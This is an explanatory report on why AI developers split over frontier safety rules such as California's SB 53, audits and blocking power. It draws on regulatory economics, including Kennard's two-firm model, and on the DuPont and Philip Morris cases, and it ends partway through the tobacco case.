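# Why AI companies split over safety regulation, and what predicts their positions

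## What rules are AI companies being asked to accept?

AI companies disagree publicly about how far governments should regulate them. The dispute is mainly about binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty or a power to block, for frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but California, New York and Illinois now have frontier-AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, compares these state laws. Some developers backed them while close competitors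 fought them.

### Who the firms are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are specialised labs, and nearly everything they sell is AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are diversified technology firms with large older businesses in advertising, software or retail and extensive data-centre capacity. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors used to train and run models. Open-weight developers, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and cannot recall the copies afterwards. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in many young AI companies. Deployers, from banks to two-person software firms, use or build on models that others made.

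The groups overlap. Google trains frontier models, designs its own chips and holds a stake in Anthropic. Meta has released many of its models with open weights.

### What each kind of rule takes from a firm

The lightest binding rules require a developer to publish how it handles severe risks and to tell the government when something goes wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the usual template. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also publish a report with each new model. It has 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are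 in imminent danger.

Nothing in SB 53 fixes how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill, called the approach "very light-touch", and Anthropic's letter of support, which the committee reprinted, argued that the duties would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. A firm still gives something up. Its voluntary promises become enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and one that materially changes the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. (The arrangement has an obvious weakness: a developer that promises little has little to break.)

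A third-party audit, in which an evaluator outside the company assesses a developer's models or practices, is a heavier burden. The developer has to show confidential material to an outsider and accept findings it did not write. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that large developers there must hire an independent party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this duty starts only in January 2028.

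Compliance auditors check whether a company did what the law and its own framework require. This is a narrower job than that of outside evaluators, who try to determine whether the model itself is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Massachusetts Senate voted for independent evaluation of models in July 2026. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the House version of the bill has no such clause, and the provision lapses unless both chambers agree by January 5, 2027. A framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June 2026 would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would let them publish their disagreements.

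Legislators have often dropped audit requirements from AI safety bills. California's legislators added mandatory audits to SB 53 but removed them before passage, and New York's removed a similar requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

Blocking power is the legal authority of a government or court to stop or reverse the release of a model. Licensing is a stricter form, because a developer must get the government's approval before releasing a model instead of being free to release it unless the government objects. In Anthropic's version of blocking power, an agency could act on a short list of violations, including a missing risk report, an evaluator who lacked independence, or a finding that a model, as deployed with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed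 the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for policymakers, one of which would require the agency to go to court for every remedy.

If the government could block dangerous AI models, as Anthropic's CEO proposed, a firm could lose control of its release date in a market where rivals ship new models every few weeks. When the proposal came out, Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The federal testing framework that followed the same month is voluntary. The government came closest to blocking a model through export law. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the government issued a directive cutting off people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

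Liability for harm doesn't require a regulator, because injured people can sue and a court decides what the developer owes. It is among the heavier rules because damages have no inherent limit. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is a thousandth of the property damage that the law counts as catastrophic, whereas a damages award could in principle cover the whole loss. Legislators have mostly kept safety duties separate from lawsuits. For example, the Illinois audit law leaves enforcement to state officials and creates no private right to sue, according to the law firm McDermott in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

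Ordinary injury law already applies to AI companies, however, so a liability bill can reduce a developer's liability as easily as increase it. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois liability bills, according to *Fortune* (Munis, 2026). The bill OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would have limited what developers owe. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy the bill's conditions by accepting the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Whether liability burdens a company more than the power to block a launch depends on the company. One with a model ready to launch may fear a three-month delay more than a lawsuit that might never come, while one with large assets and hundreds of millions of users may fear the lawsuit more.

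Compute thresholds and preemption affect whom a rule covers and whether it lasts. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The strictest tier of the EU's act starts at 10^25. Using estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two. That count is probably low, since developers often don't disclose their training figures. Preemption means a federal law that cancels or forbids state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have done this for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company can therefore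 support a federal safety bill mainly to get rid of stricter state laws.

### How outsiders learn a company's position

The best evidence of a company's position is a formal letter to a legislator or governor, or a public endorsement such as the one Anthropic issued for SB 53, because it names a bill, is dated and commits the company. Testimony is also on the record, though witnesses tend to talk about principles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that developers should not need government approval before releasing a model, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. US lobbying filings show how much a company spent and which bills or issues it raised, but the company does not have to disclose in them which side it took. Companies also reveal something about their positions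 in court, as Elon Musk's xAI did by challenging state AI laws.

Election spending shows how much a firm cares about AI regulation, but it is poor evidence of what the firm wants in a given clause. By July 2026, Anthropic had given or pledged $40 million to Public First Action, a group that favours safeguards on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz had launched Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that opposes AI regulation. Brockman's role is also hard to interpret, because an executive's politics may differ from his company's policy.

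Analysts use such evidence to assign each company a position on each bill. "Support" means the company wants the bill passed as written. "Support if amended" means it will endorse the bill once legislators make specific changes, and "oppose unless amended" means it will fight the bill until they do. "Oppose" means it wants the bill voted down or vetoed. A neutral company has considered the bill and declines to take a side. A silent company has made no statement and may hold any view.

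A company's position on a bill can be hard to classify. In 2024 Anthropic objected to SB 1047, a much stricter California bill that Newsom later vetoed. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote to him that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, calls this cautious support in *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), but Anthropic never endorsed the bill outright, so "neutral" would be equally fair. The institute lists OpenAI as having "No public stance" on SB 53, yet it cites a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. The letter doesn't mention SB 53 by number, but its aim was probably to oppose the bill.

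Trade associations make this harder, because a firm can stay silent while an association it belongs to opposes a bill. When SB 53 came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025, Anthropic was registered as a supporter, while Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were not registered on either side. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce had jointly written to oppose the bill unless it was amended. Among other things, they objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for firms to have 60 days to correct a violation.

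The Future of Life Institute attributed opposition to Google because TechNet, which represents Google, had signed a letter of opposition. It listed no public stance for Meta, although CCIA had signed the same letter and an earlier table by the institute names Meta as a CCIA member. Either convention is defensible, but applying one to Google and the other to Meta makes two firms in much the same situation look different. An association's letter is some evidence of its members' views, since they fund the association and can complain, but outsiders cannot tell from the letter which members asked for it or whether any objected.

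### The same firm, different rules

Calling a company "for" or "against" regulation is only useful when referring to a specific rule. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main policy statements of five developers. The table shows its findings on the two kinds of rule where the developers differ most clearly.

| Company | Government control over release | Outside audits |
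|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency able to test models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with measures to keep assessors independent, including random assignment |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; no position on whether it could halt a release | Yes, as a requirement in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yes, annually, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
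| Microsoft (2023 statement) | Licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of the licence, with no separate audit system |
| Meta | No review before release; government access to partly trained models instead | Not mentioned |

On paper, Microsoft accepts the most government control, because it accepts that every covered release would need a licence first. But its statement is three years older than the others and was made when licensing was more popular. Anthropic accepts both audits and rules that can block a release. OpenAI and Google hold similar positions to Anthropic's on audits but very different ones on blocking. Meta rejects review before release and does not mention audits.

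Even a single column heading can cover rules that draw different responses from the same company. In September 2026 OpenAI backed mandatory third-party audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, though CBS News, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, reported support for "parts of" the bill. Yet OpenAI and Google have split from Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

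Anthropic's record is also mixed. It published the most detailed case any developer had made for letting a government block a model. Four months later, in October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under present law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

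## Why would a company support a rule that raises its costs?

A company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more. It may also back a rule it dislikes because it expects some rule to pass anyway and wants to influence the wording. In other cases, its managers may support the rule because they think it is right. Economists and political scientists have studied the commercial motives most closely, mainly in transport, energy and climate policy.

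### Regulation that firms want

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive because new companies enter the industry to share them. For example, US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share that money with every new refiner.

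Stigler's main statistical example was limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. The first two results are consistent with a contest between interest groups. The third is also consistent with governments wanting to protect weak roads from heavy trucks.

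Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single interest, so his theory does not explain why its members would split. But he noticed that politics changes the balance of power among them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence over the government than over the market. A market leader that asks for regulation may therefore get a rule that favours its smaller competitors. California's SB 53 favours smaller developers by giving them lighter duties.

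Later writers think Stigler went too far. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses and cites the line about industry benefit as the main example. Many people also credit him with the idea of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer regulation toward their own interests and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that he never used the phrase in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a weaker version of Stigler's theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Drug-approval requirements and the US bank rules of 2010 may well have made people or banks safer, yet large firms could bear the cost far more easily than small ones. If Peltzman is right, we can tell little about whether a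 safety rule is good from the fact that a company profits from it.

Bruce Yandle encountered this puzzle in the 1970s, when he reviewed proposed federal regulations as a government economist. He expected industry to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their legal competitors once a week. The moral campaigners publicly justified a rule that also benefited businesses financially.

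Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory fits when a safety group and an AI company endorse the same bill, but it would fit equally well if the company were sincerely worried about the risk. Yandle's original article explains why a company that benefits from a rule may later change sides. The telephone company AT&T had long held a protected monopoly, but regulation barred it from the new markets that microwave, computer and satellite technology created. Once those markets promised more growth than the protected one, the protection was worth less to the company. AI firms' products and competitors change much faster than AT&T's did, so a rule that suits a developer this year may not suit it for long.

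### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm profits from a burden on its competitors. They were writing about antitrust law, which had concentrated on predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising a competitor's costs is better in that the firm need not lose money first, gains even if the competitor survives, and does not need more cash than its target. They wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless" to the firm that wants it.

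A rule that applies equally to every company can still burden some more than others. An industry-wide wage agreement, for example, raises pay by the same amount at every firm, but it hurts small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones. Requiring every developer to test its new AI models could have a similar effect if one developer already had the staff and procedures and another had to build them.

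A company profits from supporting such a rule only if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much the rule adds to competitors' costs and on how customers respond. If customers have no alternative, competitors can pass on most of the increase, which lets the company charge more too. But the price cannot rise if customers would leave at the slightest increase, and a company whose costs have gone up then loses money.

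A company may support a rule that raises its costs if the rule burdens its competitors more. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) describes how this happened with Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider. In 2004, the state's voters approved a standard requiring utilities to use renewable energy, which Xcel had opposed. Xcel then found that the standard burdened its biggest competitors, older natural-gas plants, much more than itself. Those plants' construction costs were paid off, so they could normally bid low prices, but their age made them inefficient. Xcel met its own obligation easily and gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard.

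Xcel's switch suggests that a company may not know whether a rule will help it until the rule is in force. Its opposition in 2004 would not have predicted its position three years later. Few AI companies have had to undergo mandatory audits or independent evaluations, so they too may not yet know whether such requirements would help them.

### Backing a rule to limit the damage

Some firms help to write a rule even though they expect to lose from it. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explains a company's strategy by whether the rule would help or hurt it and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A firm that expects to lose and sees little pressure will tend to oppose the rule. If it sees strong pressure, it has reason to hedge, which means accepting that some rule is coming and working to lower its cost. A firm that expects to gain will tend to support a rule that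 has a real chance of passing and stay out of the debate otherwise. Meckling based this scheme on how companies behaved while the EU's carbon market was being created. He describes these patterns as probabilities because real firms mix strategies.

Hedging makes company positions harder for analysts to label. A company that says "support if amended" may want the bill and have a few technical complaints, or it may prefer no bill and be trying to weaken the one it expects. Timing gives some indication of which. A company that asked for a rule before legislators were likely to pass one had less reason to hedge than a company that came to support a rule when it nearly had the votes to pass.

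*Breaking Ranks* (2025), a study of business coalitions in climate policy, finds that firms are most likely to unite against a rule when it would hurt most coalition members, it looks avoidable, and people they depend on, including their peers, oppose it. So a firm may also oppose a rule partly to stay in step with its allies.

Meckling and colleagues argue in *Home state effect* that when a state makes companies bear the cost of a regulation, it can change their positions on national policy and the lobbying coalitions they join. By that logic, a developer that already complies with California's law has less to lose from a federal law with the same duties, and might gain if the federal law also bound competitors that the state law doesn't cover.

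### Kennard's two-firm model

Amanda Kennard's model shows how large an advantage a firm needs before it gains from a rule. Two firms sell an identical product. The government chooses a rule of strictness r, which adds r/F to the cost of each unit a firm makes. F measures how easily the firm can comply, so a higher F means a smaller increase. Kennard calls F "green capital" because her subject is carbon regulation, but it can stand for anything that makes compliance cheaper.

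Each firm then decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. The price equals α minus the two firms' combined output, where α is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether. Apart from the rule, production costs nothing. A firm's best output is half of what remains after subtracting its competitor's output and its own unit cost from α. Solving the two firms' decisions together gives each an output of (α + rγ)/3, where

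γ = 1/F(rival) − 2/F(own).

Each firm's profit per unit equals its output, so its total profit is its output squared, or (α + rγ)²/9. A stricter rule therefore raises a firm's profit only when γ is positive, which requires the firm's F to be more than twice its rival's. The factor is two because an increase in a firm's own costs hurts it twice as much as an equal increase in its rival's costs helps it.

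Suppose α is 10, r is 3 and the rival's F is 1. The table compares a market without the rule to one where the firm has a large advantage (F of 3) and one where it has a modest advantage (F of 1.5).

| | No rule | Own F = 3 | Own F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost per unit | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival's cost per unit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Market price | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Own market share | 50% | 69% | 60% |
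| Own profit | 11.1 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Rival's profit | 11.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

With the large advantage, the firm's profit rises from 11.1 to 13.4. Its costs rise by 1 per unit, but the price rises by 1.3, as Salop and Scheffman's condition requires, so the firm earns more on each sale and also sells more. With the modest advantage, profit falls to 9. The firm still complies more cheaply than its rival and takes market share from it, but the price rises by only 1.7 while its own costs rise by 2. People who accuse a company of seeking regulation to hurt its competitors often show only that the company would find compliance easier, which in a two-firm market isn't enough to show that it would profit from the rule.

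The example also shows why opponents of a rule often outspend its supporters. Even with the large advantage, the supporter gains 2.3 while its rival loses 8.3. In the political part of the model, each firm offers the policymaker contributions that depend on the rule she chooses, and she weighs the money against her own view of the right policy. When a rule lowers the two firms' combined profit, as this one does, it passes only if she already sees some value in it. As the value she sees in it falls to zero, so does the supporter's contribution, but the opponent keeps paying so that the supporter can't win her over.

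Oil-industry opponents lobbied hard against the Kyoto climate treaty under President George W. Bush, whose administration was already hostile to climate rules. Kennard found no sign of significant pressure from companies on the other side. Her model would predict that an AI developer that stood to gain from a strict rule would also stay silent if the government had no interest in passing one.

She also finds that making compliance easier for the weaker firm can lead to a weaker rule. Lower costs should make regulation more acceptable, but they also shrink the stronger firm's advantage and therefore its reason to lobby for the rule. If shared testing tools or government help let every AI developer comply at similar cost, opposition might soften, but the most enthusiastic corporate supporter might also lose interest.

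### More competitors, and competitors the rule does not reach

With more firms in the market, a smaller advantage is enough. The supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* gives the condition for N firms, all of them subject to the rule:

F(own) > N/(N − 1) × H.

H is the harmonic mean of the competitors' F values, so 1/H is their average cost increase at r = 1. A firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than (N − 1)/N of the average increase among its competitors. With two firms the limit is one-half, as before. With five it is four-fifths, and in a very crowded market any below-average increase is enough. The firm with an F of 1.5, which lost money against one rival with an F of 1, would gain against four such rivals.

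Foreign competitors outside the rule push the bar back up. If only M of the N firms are subject to it, the condition becomes

F(own) > N/(M − 1) × H,

where H now covers only the domestic competitors. Suppose two of the five firms are foreign. The firm then needs an F of more than 2.5 times its domestic competitors' average, compared with 1.25 times when the rule binds everyone, and the firm with an F of 1.5 loses again. If all its competitors are foreign, no advantage is large enough, because the rule burdens nobody else. The foreign firms always gain, since they can sell at the higher price without bearing any of the cost.

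In this calculation, a "foreign" competitor is any company that sells a close substitute without being bound by the rule, whatever its nationality. A domestic AI company below a law's compute threshold could count, and so could a developer abroad whose open-weight model customers could download regardless of the law. A leading developer that hoped to profit from a safety rule would therefore want it to cover most of its close competitors. The number of close competitors depends on what the customer needs. A bank that needs the most capable model has only a handful of suppliers to choose from, while dozens can serve someone who wants routine text summarised.

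### The test on the 2009 cap-and-trade bill

Kennard tested her argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate the next year. Companies in the same industry took different sides. BP promoted the bill while Exxon Mobil was still denying the threat of climate change. Farm groups also split, with the National Farmers Union supporting the bill and the American Farm Bureau lobbying against it. Kennard estimates that at least about 35% of the firms that lobbied on the bill wanted it to pass, and about a third of them were electric utilities.

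Investors seem to have expected the law to help some manufacturers and hurt others. Kennard compared manufacturers' share returns after the House vote with the returns predicted from how their shares had previously moved with the wider market. Average returns were lower than predicted in nearly every industry, but in many industries a minority of firms did better than predicted.

Her main test was whether firms with high-cost competitors were more likely to back the bill. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. She estimated costs from location, because carbon limits would raise energy prices most in places that depended on coal. She first measured the share of a firm's competitors in postal areas where power stations burned more coal than the median, and then the share in areas with coal reserves. She began with 8,216 listed US companies,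 but missing data left 531 for the first measure and 2,724 for the second.

Competitors' costs were a statistically significant predictor of support on both measures. A firm whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill, an increase of roughly half a percentage point from a very low starting rate of 0.8%. Neither the firm's own estimated costs nor its market share had a significant effect.

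The finding on competitors is the best statistical evidence for the theory, and Kennard describes it as "purely correlational". At a baseline support rate of 0.8%, the larger sample would include only about twenty supporters, so a few unusual companies could greatly affect the result, though it held when she excluded extreme cases. She also located firms by their headquarters, which may be far from their factories. In a check of 100 companies, about 15% had their headquarters and production in entirely different places. She then scrambled the locations of 15% of firms a thousand times, and the original estimates were stronger than 95% of the scrambled ones.

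The result for firms' own costs is harder to reconcile with the model. Kennard takes it as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But relative costs include a firm's own cost, which has twice the weight of the rival's in her formula. If the location measure captured costs well, firms in coal-dependent areas should have been clearly less supportive. The most likely explanation is that location is a poor measure of one company's costs, which also depend on the age and efficiency of its plants, but a better measure of the average across many competitors. The evidence on foreign competition is even weaker. Competitors' costs were less closely linked to support in industries with the most imports, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

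Aluminium makers were among the most sharply divided over the bill. Energy is about a fifth of the cost of making aluminium. Alcoa, one of the bill's most vocal supporters, had long-term hydropower contracts covering nearly 70% of its smelting, according to a 2017 company filing. Its competitor Noranda ran a single smelter in Missouri on power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it passed.

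The two companies' costs predict which side each took but don't fully explain why Alcoa wanted the bill. Aluminium trades at a world price, and the US was importing about 60% of the primary aluminium it used. Higher costs at Noranda would hardly have affected that price, so Alcoa had little to gain from them. Hedging explains Alcoa's support at least as well as a wish to raise Noranda's costs. Alcoa was a founding member of the US Climate Action Partnership, a business group whose draft legislation was the model for the House bill, and the final text included special provisions for energy-intensive industries facing foreign competition.

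### What the model leaves out

Kennard's model covers only costs that grow with output. Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is fixed, because a developer needs one safety framework and one audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the literature has traditionally focused on variable costs. When costs are fixed, size can become an advantage. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) classified more than 30,000 US lobbying reports by machine and found that larger firms were more likely to favour stricter rules, whereas Kennard found no effect of market share. Both findings may be right, because a carbon price mostly raises the cost of each unit, while the lobbying reports covered many kinds of regulation.

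The basic model also has no new entrants. When Kennard adds them in the supplement, a rule strict enough to keep the next competitor out can benefit even the weaker of the two established firms. Both firms might then support the rule, and there would be no split between them.

Some AI rules, such as liability and the power to block a launch, create a risk of a large loss rather than a cost per unit. A company that is unlikely to be blocked might still oppose the blocking power because it has the most valuable launch to lose.

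The model leaves out reputation because α stays the same whatever the rule. If customers trusted AI products more once outsiders had checked them, they might pay more, and α would rise. In the worked example, an increase in α from 10 to 11 would restore the profit of the firm with the modest advantage from 9 to its original 11.1. A company could then support a rule that raised its costs even if it gained nothing from its competitor's difficulties. An accident at one developer could also frighten customers away from all of them, which would give a careful firm a reason to want minimum standards for the rest.

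Finally, the firms in the model care only about profit, but a company's leaders may support a safety rule because they believe the technology is dangerous. This motive is hard to separate from commercial advantage because the belief can create the advantage. A developer that had built its safety practices out of conviction, before a law such as SB 53 required them, would have a high F as a result, and both its beliefs and its profits would then favour the bill. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its competitors would be better evidence of conviction. To recognise such a case, an analyst has to estimate who bears the cost before checking which companies endorsed the rule, since otherwise any endorsement could be taken as proof that the company stood to gain.

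## What split earlier industries over regulation?

In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, began to support limits on them. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, endorsed tobacco regulation in 2000. In 2019 four carmakers settled with California over vehicle emissions, while several large competitors sided with the federal government, which wanted weaker rules. Most of these companies had a commercial reason for their positions, and people still argue about how much it mattered.

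### Ozone: DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic and cheap to make, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which breaks down the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont then had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

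DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for better research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Its customers acted before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. A US ban on most CFC aerosols soon followed.

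When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict the other uses, DuPont helped to organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight the plan. The danger to the company then receded, as scientists cut their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

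Three things had changed by 1986. First, CFCs had become less profitable. Losing the aerosol market had left US producers with too much capacity, so they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation, and DuPont was giving its large customers substantial discounts on the two main CFCs. Second, scientists had new findings about ozone loss. In 1985 British researchers reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted, and the next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Third, domestic regulation looked more likely. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict US rules were inevitable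 unless the industry acted first.

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. This ended the industry's united front, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and the French company Atochem opposed a treaty until the negotiations ended.

DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were legal and plentiful, so governments had to create the market for substitutes. Customers would probably then accept the price, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Making substitutes also took difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, which would keep most small producers out. DuPont could therefore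 hope to replace a poor business with a better one, in addition to any gain of the kind in Kennard's model.

DuPont still wanted a gradual transition of 20 to 30 years, whereas the EPA was pressing for a complete phase-out within a decade. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required production to fall by half before the end of the century. DuPont backed the treaty because it preferred it to a faster domestic phase-out, and because US officials assured the company that it would give European producers no advantage. Six months after the signing, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

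DuPont gained less than it had hoped. By 1989 it claimed the lead in manufacturing HFC-134a, the main substitute for refrigeration, with production due several months before that of its British competitor ICI. But electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a replacement solvent. This undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress took some of the extra revenue from scarce CFCs through a windfall-profits tax. It also set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of the substitutes then in production.

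DuPont says it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had settled the company's direction in 1986, when it understood the commercial prospects well. The science was also much less certain then than in 1988. Researchers were still arguing over whether industrial chlorine or some natural process caused the ozone hole.

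Patent records count against a cruder version of the profit account, in which DuPont already had its substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to force people to buy them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared 14 candidate molecules with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents that mentioned the substitutes were few and flat in number before governments signed the treaty in 1987, then climbed gradually to several times their earlier level. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to file as soon as the treaty was signed. Chemists had known most of the molecules on paper for decades, but nobody had yet worked out how to make them cheaply at scale, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them.

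DuPont was therefore counting on its ability to outdo competitors in developing substitutes, when that competition had barely started. Falkner's spending figures are consistent with this. The company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor.

Dugoua also tested whether consumer pressure drove the research. It probably didn't, since patents rose about as much for molecules with no use in consumer products as for the rest. But public alarm could still have influenced DuPont's change of sides in 1986, because it could reach the company through Congress and the EPA as easily as through sales. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, stressed diplomacy and luck. In his account, the outcome was in doubt until the last minute, and President Reagan, who had twice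 had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents in his own administration. That helps explain the treaty, but not why DuPont had changed sides a year earlier.

The threat of domestic rules best explains when DuPont changed its position. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, yet DuPont defended them for most of that period. The prospect of profit explains why the company chose to help write the rule once the threat returned. Neither the threat nor the prospect of profit would have had much effect without the science, which had created the threat.

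### Tobacco: Philip Morris asks for a regulator

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, and Philip Morris and the other major manufacturers sued together. In February 2000, before the case was decided, Philip Morris said publicly that it was open to some regulation by the FDA. The Supreme Court ruled in March that Congress had never given the agency authority over cigarettes, and Philip Morris spent much of the next decade lobbying for a law that would.

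The 1990s were disastrous for Philip Morris. *Fortune* ranked it the second most admired US corporation in 1990 and 147th in 1997 (Barker 2009, *Thank You for Regulating*). In 1994, tobacco executives swore to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. In 1998, the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion to settle claims over the cost of smoking. Philip Morris lost about $83 billion in market value in 1998 and 1999.

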